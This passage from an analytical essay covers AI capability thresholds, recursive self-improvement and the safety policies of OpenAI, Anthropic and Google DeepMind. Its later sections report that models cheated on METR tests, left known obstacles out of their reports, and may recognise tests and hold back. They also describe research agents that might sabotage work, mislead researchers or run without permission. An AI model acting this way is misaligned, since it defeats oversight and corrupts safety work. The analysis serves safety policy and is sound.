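Neither condition seems to hold for much of AI research now. A failed experiment usually wastes some computing time and injures nobody. Reliability also seems to be improving faster than it did at Tesla, taking about a year for each additional nine by Ord's original method. Once an AI system is good enough, it can also spread faster than self-driving cars. Waymo needs a car for every ride, and FutureSearch counts 4,488 cars in its November recall filings. An AI company can switch all its staff to a new model in a day, if it has the chips to run it.

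Karpathy accepts that software is far easier to change than anything physical, but he doesn't think programming is exempt from the march of nines. A mistake in code that handles personal data can expose hundreds of millions of people. In AI research, too, an error in the settings of a company's largest training run could waste months, though an error in a small experiment does little harm. The wait should therefore be short for small experiments and longer for the decisions that commit most of the computing power.

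Recent results are consistent with systems spending little time just below a threshold when failure has few consequences. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra, released about two months after Sol, scored 62.7% with the same kind of test software. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded at every one. These results show that a system can go from failing at something to doing it well in one release, which leaves outsiders little time to study the stage in between. They don't show a small gain having a large effect, because Astra was a large improvement on Sol.

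### Gains without a new training run

A system just below a threshold may cross it before its successor arrives, because people can improve a finished model with better tools, better software around it or more computing power when it runs. These improvements don't require training a new leading model, which takes months and a great deal of money.

Well before the current models, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its original training. It measured each technique's benefit by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase on the tests where they helped, and a few matched more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique required further training, this typically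 cost less than 1% of the original run. In Epoch AI's data, a fivefold increase in training computing power goes with a gain of about ten ECI points. However, the techniques helped with particular tasks, so no single one would have raised a model's general score by that much.

GPT-6 Astra is a current example. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested the model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes down. The other adds the memory features that raised Sol's score in OpenAI's own test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons.

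| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score is 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, and the higher score was also cheaper to get, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Both scores come from the same model, so the difference isn't progress over time. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one by its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol scored with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement from Sol to Astra is 55 percentage points, and the other 37 come from changing the harness.

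The table also shows that gains of different kinds don't simply add up. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than triples the score with the standard harness, but makes almost no difference with the memory features, because the score is already close to 100%. A developer that has added good memory may therefore gain little from more reasoning on such a task.

How much the model's abilities changed is debatable. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes the same change for Sol, says that ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex already use both settings. For people who use those products, nothing improved when ARC Prize added the second harness, because the standard score had understated what the model could already do for them. Someone who had connected the model to their own software without the memory features would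 see a real and immediate gain from enabling them. In both cases, an observer who relied on the standard score would have thought the model was much further from mastering the games than it was.

A model can also write its own tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third setup, where it could run code. In one maze game, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions. Some of its tools grew into small software libraries. Developers don't have to think of improvements like these, and a model that keeps its tools could be more capable at the end of a project than at the start.

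But there is a limit to how much a model can improve without retraining. A feature that restores lost memory can do so only once, and better memory may not help a model that is bad at choosing research questions choose better ones. Gains without retraining are most likely to matter when a system already has nearly everything it needs to cross the threshold.

### Models the public has not seen

Outsiders usually judge how close AI is to a threshold from the models they can use, but companies have newer ones, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

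Suppose a company's best model improves steadily by 15 ECI points a year, and the company releases a model every four months after testing it for two. On release day, its best internal model is 2.5 points ahead of its best public one. The lead grows to 7.5 points just before the next release. If a threshold lies three points above the newest public model, the company will cross it internally about two weeks after releasing that model, and the public will get a model above the threshold three and a half months later. Testing models for longer before release, which a company might do for safety, widens the gap unless the company also slows its internal work.

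The gap can make smooth progress look abrupt. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes this point about Go, the board game in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best players. Inside the company, the program's measured playing strength may have risen continuously over a few years, but to everyone else it seemed to appear suddenly. Gradualists would be right to call that progress continuous, but this wouldn't have helped anyone outside the company prepare for it.

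When a system crosses a usefulness threshold in some other field, the gap mostly means that the public hears about it late. The gap matters more for a feedback threshold, because companies use their unreleased models for AI research. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that once AI can automate AI research, development could get out of control quietly inside a laboratory, with no earlier event to alarm people. Staff there would notice faster progress, but they might not know how far it would go.

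### Why developers may hurry when they are close

Developers can also shorten the wait, because a company gains more from moving quickly when it is close to a decisive advantage than when the advantage is years away.

Suppose two companies are level in a race to some threshold, and nobody can predict which will get there first or by how much. While the threshold is far off, the eventual lead has a standard deviation of 12 months, so it will probably be less than a year in either direction. If one company saves a month, that changes who wins in only about 3% of cases. When they are close to the threshold, the standard deviation might be two months, and saving a month would change the winner in about 19% of cases. Saving a month is then roughly six times as likely to change the winner, so a company might make sacrifices or take risks that it would have refused earlier.

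The other company has the same incentive. If both save a month, neither gains on the other, but both have a month less to prepare before they cross the threshold. Each may also find it harder to slow down alone, because it cannot see how close its rival is.

A company in a race might drop some of its reviews to save time. As in the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, this could take the loop over the feedback threshold without any improvement in the AI. But dropping reviews could also let more mistakes through, which would weaken the loop.

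Developers may not race, because being close to a dangerous capability also gives them a reason for caution, and Anthropic has postponed its next large training run. The two-company example assumes that each company cares mainly about being first and that the winner gains a lasting advantage. If the second company can catch up within weeks, saving a month is worth much less. It may be worth nothing if crossing the threshold carelessly would harm both companies.

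### How errors in distance become errors in time

When progress is fast, even a good estimate of the distance to a threshold leaves little certainty about the date. If a threshold were three points above the best current model on the ECI, a model would cross it in 2.4 months at 15 points a year, which is slightly below the recent pace. With an uncertainty of two points either way, the gap could be anywhere from one to five points.

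| Distance to the threshold | Time to cross at 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 3 points | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 points | 4 months | 2 months |

These times are short compared with how long careful testing takes. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, slightly longer than the middle estimate of 2.4 months. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range, longer than any time in the table. An evaluator who started work when the system was three points short of the threshold could easily finish after it had crossed.

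Three points is also small compared with the other sources of change. By Epoch AI's data, a company would expect to gain that much from about 60% more computing power in training. In the example of the company with unreleased models, its internal lead was about three points on the day of a release and more than twice that by the next release.

The table makes the problem look easier than it is, because nobody knows where on the ECI any such threshold lies. Suppose the best guess is still three points ahead, but the threshold could be ten points higher or lower than that. A model might then have crossed it more than five months ago, or might not cross it for more than ten months. Even a ten-point margin would be hard to justify for most thresholds, because the ability that matters for some kind of research may not rise in step with a model's overall score. Better tools can also move a model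 past a usefulness threshold while its ECI stays the same.

### Whether anyone can recognise the position in advance

All this assumes that "just below a threshold" describes something real about a system before it crosses. A sceptic can object that people only learn afterwards that a system was close. Any system that hasn't transformed research might be one small step from doing so, and if nothing happens, a believer can always say that the step is still to come.

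Self-driving cars support the objection. Karpathy was an expert who had seen the car perform perfectly, and he still thought it was almost ready when it was years from public use. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of the point. They write in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that nobody could have told by looking at primate brains where the line lay between a society of monkeys and a society that walks on the moon. They take this as a reason not to wait for a warning. But if outsiders can't see where a threshold is, they also can't know that today's AI is close to one.

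The commenter on Astral Codex Ten complains that after any event, a gradualist can find a measure, group or period for which progress follows a straight line. If supporters of thresholds and gradualists can choose their threshold or measure after seeing the result, no result can count against either side.

Both sides could avoid this by making predictions. A useful prediction would specify the task, the measure, the gain that should be enough and the effect it should have. Someone might predict, for example, that a model three ECI points better than the current one will let a certain team stop reviewing repairs to its training runs, and that the team will then complete twice as many experiments. If the better model arrives and the team completes only 10% more, the prediction has failed.

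One correct prediction could be luck, so a test would need many predictions, including some about systems that nobody considers close to a threshold. Suppose forecasters label ten systems as near a threshold and ten as far from one. The labels help predict which systems will cross if seven of the first ten and only one of the others cross within two releases, but not if seven cross in each group.

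A more direct way to test whether a system lacks just one ability is to supply that ability in some other way. In the earlier example of a project that needs five abilities, a system with four at 95% and memory at 10% completes about 8% of projects. If a person acts as a perfect memory for it, the rate should rise to about 81%. If a second ability is also at 10%, the system starts below 1%, and supplying memory raises the rate to only about 9%. The difference would be obvious after a few dozen projects. OpenAI's change to the ARC-AGI-3 software was in effect a test of this kind, and the large rise in the score suggests that lost memory was the main thing holding the model back in those games. Nobody has published a comparable result for whole research projects.

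Showing that a system has passed a threshold of very high reliability takes a different kind of evidence, and much more of it. If a system completes n independent tasks without failing, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a system has reached the 98.9% in the researcher's example would therefore take about 280 tasks in a row without a failure, and showing 99.99% would take about 30,000. Patel's standard of one mistake in 27,000 drives would take about 80,000 flawless drives, so one perfect trip around Palo Alto was almost no evidence of meeting it. A developer can collect this many results quickly for short tasks that a program can check, but for projects that take weeks, it may have to act long before it has enough results.

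Being just below a feedback threshold should be easier to observe from inside a company, at least if the loop has had time to settle. If a company's pace settles at twice its old level while outside inputs keep growing steadily, its loop is only about halfway to the threshold. A loop of strength 0.9 would make progress ten times as fast, and one of 0.95 twenty times as fast. Anyone who claims a company is just below the threshold therefore has to predict that its pace will rise well beyond double.

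## What should be done before a threshold is crossed

Nobody can say exactly where a feedback threshold lies, but a company can set policy thresholds, which are levels of capability for which it decides its response in advance. OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023 in its Preparedness Framework, well before its models came near them. The company describes the framework as a guide to spotting progress in capability and planning how to respond.

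### Company thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all set thresholds for AI research. The table paraphrases the definitions in their 2025 policies.

| Company | Condition | What the company then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Meet a high standard of security |
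| OpenAI (Critical) | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Protect the model against theft by most attackers, and argue in writing that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable |
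| Anthropic | Two years of progress at the average pace of 2018–2024 take one year | Protect the model against theft by states, at a minimum |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress becomes much faster, for example twice the pace of 2020–2024 | Strengthen security |
| Google DeepMind | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Strengthen security further |

Companies revise these policies often. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR still applied this version of OpenAI's framework in June 2026, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around regular risk reports, so the obligations in its two rows no longer apply. It still has a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress.

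Some of these conditions concern what a model can do, which an evaluator can test before the company relies on it. Others concern the pace of the company's research, which is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure a change in pace until it has happened. If "several months" in OpenAI's Critical definition means three, a company working at five times the old pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before it met that condition. The other condition, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner, but only if someone recognised that a model had reached that level.

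None of the levels marks the feedback threshold. A loop of strength 0.8 eventually makes progress five times as fast, so a company could reach the Critical pace while its progress still depended on outside inputs. A company could also cross the feedback threshold long before it reached that pace. In the earlier table, a loop of strength 1.2 took three rounds of development to reach it, or about a year and a half at six months per round.

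### Two similar models with different ratings

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated Astra, but not Sol, High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three models of the July generation below that level. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released externally, but an unreleased model may have reached it earlier. Both Astra and Sol are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

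OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests for the High level. Mowshowitz quotes its descriptions of five:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model code and logs from experiments that failed at OpenAI and asks for the cause.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference program, with the same output.
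- NanoGPT asks the model to cut the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite asks it to improve an existing language model at a particular task, with a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- MLE-Bench Revised asks it to train a model on data from a machine learning competition, and ranks the resulting predictions against reference solutions.

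OpenAI assigns the first two tests to an initial stage and the others to a secondary stage. The secondary tests are closer to the feedback loop because they require the AI system to produce a better model or a faster way of training one.

Mowshowitz singles out the NanoGPT result as "a huge jump". He takes it as a sign of how quickly AI goes from not very helpful at a task to very helpful once it is good enough. That should happen early for tasks like NanoGPT, where a program can measure the result. Mowshowitz doesn't think the five tests give a great picture by themselves, but he considers them good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the models.

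Astra and Sol score nearly the same on two broader measures. Mowshowitz notes that the gap is very small on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, although several other tests show substantial differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. A policy threshold based on either measure would probably have treated the two models alike.

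This could mean that Astra passed a usefulness threshold for some research tasks with little extra general capability, or that OpenAI had to set a cutoff somewhere and the two models happened to fall on either side of it. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because two models can receive different ratings whether they are one point apart or fifty.

If Sol also costs a fifth as much as Astra to run on research tasks, a laboratory can run five copies of Sol for the price of one Astra. Those five copies would get more done even if Astra were three times as productive per copy, as long as Sol could do the task at all. OpenAI also says that many of its employees use Sol as their default model. A model below the High level may therefore speed up OpenAI's research more than the model above it. A company that rated each model separately would miss this.

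### What followed from the High rating

OpenAI says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to both models, expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. It also limited access to a version of Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. That restriction concerns hacking rather than self-improvement, and most of the other measures cover both models or the company's internal work as a whole. So the difference in rating seems to have had little effect on the safeguards. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's steps "are not nothing", but he doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

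Research needs its own safeguards because of the dangers that OpenAI wants to prevent. A model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, put security flaws into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but if it got past review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models. Research agents might also obtain passwords or copies of a model and run without permission.

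This changes the earlier calculation about when people can stop checking AI's work, because that calculation treated failures as accidents that do a known average amount of harm. If a model made harmful changes on purpose, it could choose the ones that do the most damage or are hardest to notice, so a 99% success rate on ordinary work would be little reassurance. A less dramatic problem already exists in how models report on their work. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles. A researcher who relies on those reports instead of checking the work would miss some failures.

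### Acceleration before full automation

A company that watches only for full automation of AI research can overlook a large acceleration before that point. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR reviewed the report in May and objected that the argument missed the possibility of AI substantially accelerating AI research before it could do all of it.

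For example, if AI makes 80% of research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of about 3.6 times. The company would be making more than three years of progress in one, even though it could truthfully say that its model can't replace its researchers.

METR also objected to the evidence. Besides the problems with the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a better survey and other evidence that could give earlier warning. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only source.

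METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That evidence reasonably supports a judgement about Opus 4.6, but relying on evidence that arrives only after release would be a poor way to handle a system near a threshold.

A threshold based on the pace of research avoids this objection. Anthropic's 2025 policy included one called "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of average progress in one year. In November 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic had crossed it. METR estimated that month that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes her claim plausible, but whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends on two details of the definition.

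METR compared the recent pace of progress with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2025 definition used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress in METR's comparison period was already 20% faster than the older average, METR's main estimate would be equivalent to 2.4 times that average. Its low estimate of 1.3 would be equivalent to about 1.6 times, which is still below the threshold.

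Whether the threshold has been reached may also depend on what caused the acceleration. METR's main estimate is right at the threshold if faster progress from any source counts. If only AI's contribution counts, the earlier calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.67, which is below the threshold.

Anthropic has been more cautious about the measurement than Cotra. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat also quotes him promising a report on where the company stands against the policy and on new safety and security measures. But Anthropic has declared its current threshold met on the basis of models it expects to build, so it can act on that declaration without knowing whether today's speed-up is 1.7 or 2.

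### Safety margins

Acting before a model is shown to have crossed a threshold leaves a safety margin for errors in measuring how far away the threshold is. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in August. It rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Tests and expert opinion led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. Less than four weeks later, it rated Astra Critical, so waiting for certainty would have meant losing most of a month of preparation.

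The margin has to cover whatever can happen between one test and when safeguards are in place. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs two months to install safeguards, and can measure capability to within two ECI points.

| What the margin has to cover | ECI points at 15 a year | At 30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress between tests | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Progress while the company installs safeguards | 2.5 | 5 |
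| Measurement error | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8.25 | 14.5 |

If its model improved by 15 points a year, the company would have to start preparing more than half a year before the model reached the threshold. To allow for gains made without retraining, it would have to start even earlier.

In its first scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, and designed its tests with a sixfold buffer. If each doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points, the interval was 9 points and the buffer about 11.6, which left 2.6 points for everything other than progress between tests. At 15 points a year, models gain 2.6 points in about two months, less time than METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic.

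Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "alert thresholds", which are test scores low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Setting these scores requires forecasting how quickly models will improve.

No practical safety margin can make up for a very poor measurement. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, Buntz reports. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the recent rate. Starting safeguards 16 months early on every model would be impractical, so it makes more sense to improve the test.

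Test scores may also understate what models can do if models recognise tests and hold back. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being tested than with GPT-6 Astra. In biology, the company's own tests showed very little progress, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra did worse because it recognised the tests, though the evaluators may have measured different skills. If he is right, companies should act earlier than an average of the scores suggests.

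### Tests on a schedule

Companies usually test a model before releasing it, but a finished model can become more capable when somebody connects it to better tools. Regular tests would catch such gains, which is their main advantage over tests at release. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Testing on a fixed schedule becomes less protective as progress speeds up. At 15 points a year, a model improves by 3.75 points between quarterly tests, but if the pace doubles, it improves by 7.5. The gaps would therefore grow as the feedback loop strengthened. A company could instead test each time its models gained a fixed number of points. To keep the gap at 3.75 points after the pace doubled, it would have to test every six or seven weeks.

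A company can't repeat an 11-week assessment every six weeks, but it could run quick automatic tests on every new internal version and start a slower investigation when the scores rise. OpenAI already has a suitable internal index for recursive self-improvement, which covers debugging research systems, running experiments and improving other models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI would still have to find out how a 16.2-point gain affects the speed of its research, because the points have no fixed meaning.

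### Letting outsiders see inside

Disclosure tells the public about models a company has but hasn't revealed. It could also reduce uncertainty among rivals, who may hurry because they don't know how close the others are.

Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report show how difficult disclosure is in practice. McCandlish objected to revealing what drives the speed-up, which is less of a reason to withhold the speed itself. A company could publish the ECI score of its best internal model every month without explaining how it trained the model. Outsiders could then see how far that model was ahead of the company's public models and whether the lead was growing.

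Publishing the score could ease a race or make it worse. If two companies each think the other is about to win, learning that neither is close should calm both. But a company that learns it is two months behind may drop its reviews to catch up.

Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories would learn more than they could from any published score. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories and named METR as a suitable organisation. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. McCandlish says METR's November assessment began before this commitment and is separate from it, but illustrates why evaluators are useful.

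An evaluator already working inside an AI company can start testing a model on the day it finishes training. If a model can cross a threshold in 2.4 months and an assessment from scratch takes 2.5, an outside evaluator starting that day would finish too late. An evaluator inside the company could also notice if it stopped reviewing AI-written work, which no test of the model would show.

Evaluators would have less influence if the company controlled everything they could tell the public. A company could agree in advance on a few things that evaluators may always publish, such as whether they believe a threshold has been crossed and how confident they are. The company would find it harder to refuse after a bad result than before one. The timing of the November report illustrates the pressures involved, since Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

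### A slower pace

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed coordination within the industry, cooperation between countries, and embedded evaluators.

Slowing AI progress gives people more time before a threshold is crossed, even if they misjudge how far away it is. A model three ECI points short of a threshold crosses it in 2.4 months at 15 points a year, and in 7.2 months at 5 points a year. If the gap could be anywhere from one to five points, the same slowdown moves the earliest possible crossing from about three weeks away to about ten. People can use the extra time to look for the threshold and install safeguards if they find it, though slowing down doesn't make the threshold easier to find.

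Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a frontier model for research on more capable ones. This makes a six-month round of development only about 8% longer, so the delay itself does little to weaken the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The value of the wait depends on what Anthropic tests in those two weeks, and on whether a bad result would stop it from using the model.

### Thresholds for the research process

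The measures so far mostly focus on the AI model. But a company can strengthen its feedback loop without changing the AI model by removing people from the process, as in the earlier example based on Burtsev's model.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has taken up this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson asks how to distinguish ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In one configuration, a model suggests changes to the training code and a researcher approves each one. In another, the same model changes the code, starts the training run and selects which version to keep. A threshold based on the model's abilities would apply equally to both, but one based on the configuration could require stronger safeguards for the second only.

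Such a line would address instability that comes from changes in how a company works. It would also be easier to observe than a usefulness threshold, because managers know whether a rule requires human approval. But approval can become a formality. A researcher who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each. The researcher is still part of the loop, but may no longer limit its speed or catch its mistakes. The line would therefore have to specify how much checking counts as approval.

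Non-profit organisations in California have asked a court to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes. They also want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. A court order would bind all five groups, so none would have to slow down alone. But judges would have to decide what counts as autonomous, and developers elsewhere could carry on.

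### The case against acting early

One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. The GPT-6.2 ratings are one example, and the previous generation's are another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller model Luna by itself, from a fairly vague prompt. To many people, one AI system training another sounds like self-improvement, yet OpenAI rated every GPT-5.6 model below its High level.

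How much this objection matters depends on whether the effects of AI rise gradually or jump at a sharp threshold. If they rise gradually, a line that is a few points too high or too low does little harm, because the models on either side have similar effects. If there is a sharp threshold, the right place for the line isn't arbitrary, but nobody knows where it is and a mistake could be serious. The objection is therefore a good reason to use several measures and a safety margin, but a weaker reason to have no lines at all, because a company without them would have to decide what is too dangerous while a finished model was waiting for release.

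False alarms are a more practical worry. If a company delays a model for a month and nothing was wrong, it loses sales and its customers wait a month longer for a better product. Suppose that delay does one unit of harm, and crossing a threshold unprepared would do 20. If the delay would prevent the larger harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crossing is above 5%. But when the chance is just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 delays will turn out to be unnecessary. Someone who saw only the results could conclude that the policy was a waste, even though each delay was a good bet.

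People may also stop taking alarms seriously after the first few, and no one can confirm that the harm would be 20 units rather than two. If it would be two, the company should delay only if the chance of a crossing is above 50%. It makes sense to use measures with small downsides early and those with large downsides late. An extra round of tests with a downside of a tenth of a unit needs far less justification than a month's delay, and it can show whether the delay is necessary.

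The hardest objection to answer is that a slowdown by some companies helps the rest. Suppose the leading company is six ECI points short of a threshold and its rival is nine short, and both improve by 15 points a year. The leader would cross in 4.8 months and the rival in 7.2. If the leader alone slows to 10 points a year, both cross in 7.2 months. If it slows any further, the rival crosses first. The leader can therefore delay the first crossing by at most 2.4 months, its initial lead, and it may give an advantage to a less careful company.

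Two or three months would still be useful if the leader spent them on safeguards just before the threshold, but it would have to know the threshold was close. A joint slowdown would gain much more time. If both companies slowed to 5 points a year, the first crossing would be 14.4 months away instead of 4.8. This is why Amodei's proposal includes coordination. Disclosure and embedded evaluators matter even to people who mainly want a slower pace, because a company is more likely to keep an agreement to slow down if it can see that its rivals are keeping it too.

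Political support for that kind of agreement is limited. President Donald Trump and Nvidia head Jensen Huang both reject slowing down, and ETV Bharat notes that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. There is a serious argument for their position. If better AI would speed up medical research, delaying it by a year would make patients wait a year longer for the resulting treatments. Huang also has a commercial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use.

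The harm caused by delay is a strong argument against a long general slowdown, but a much weaker one against extra tests, disclosure or evaluators, which need not delay anything for long. Self-policing is weak because it relies on each company to hold back when doing so is most likely to lose it the race, and outsiders who cannot see the company's internal models cannot tell whether it did.
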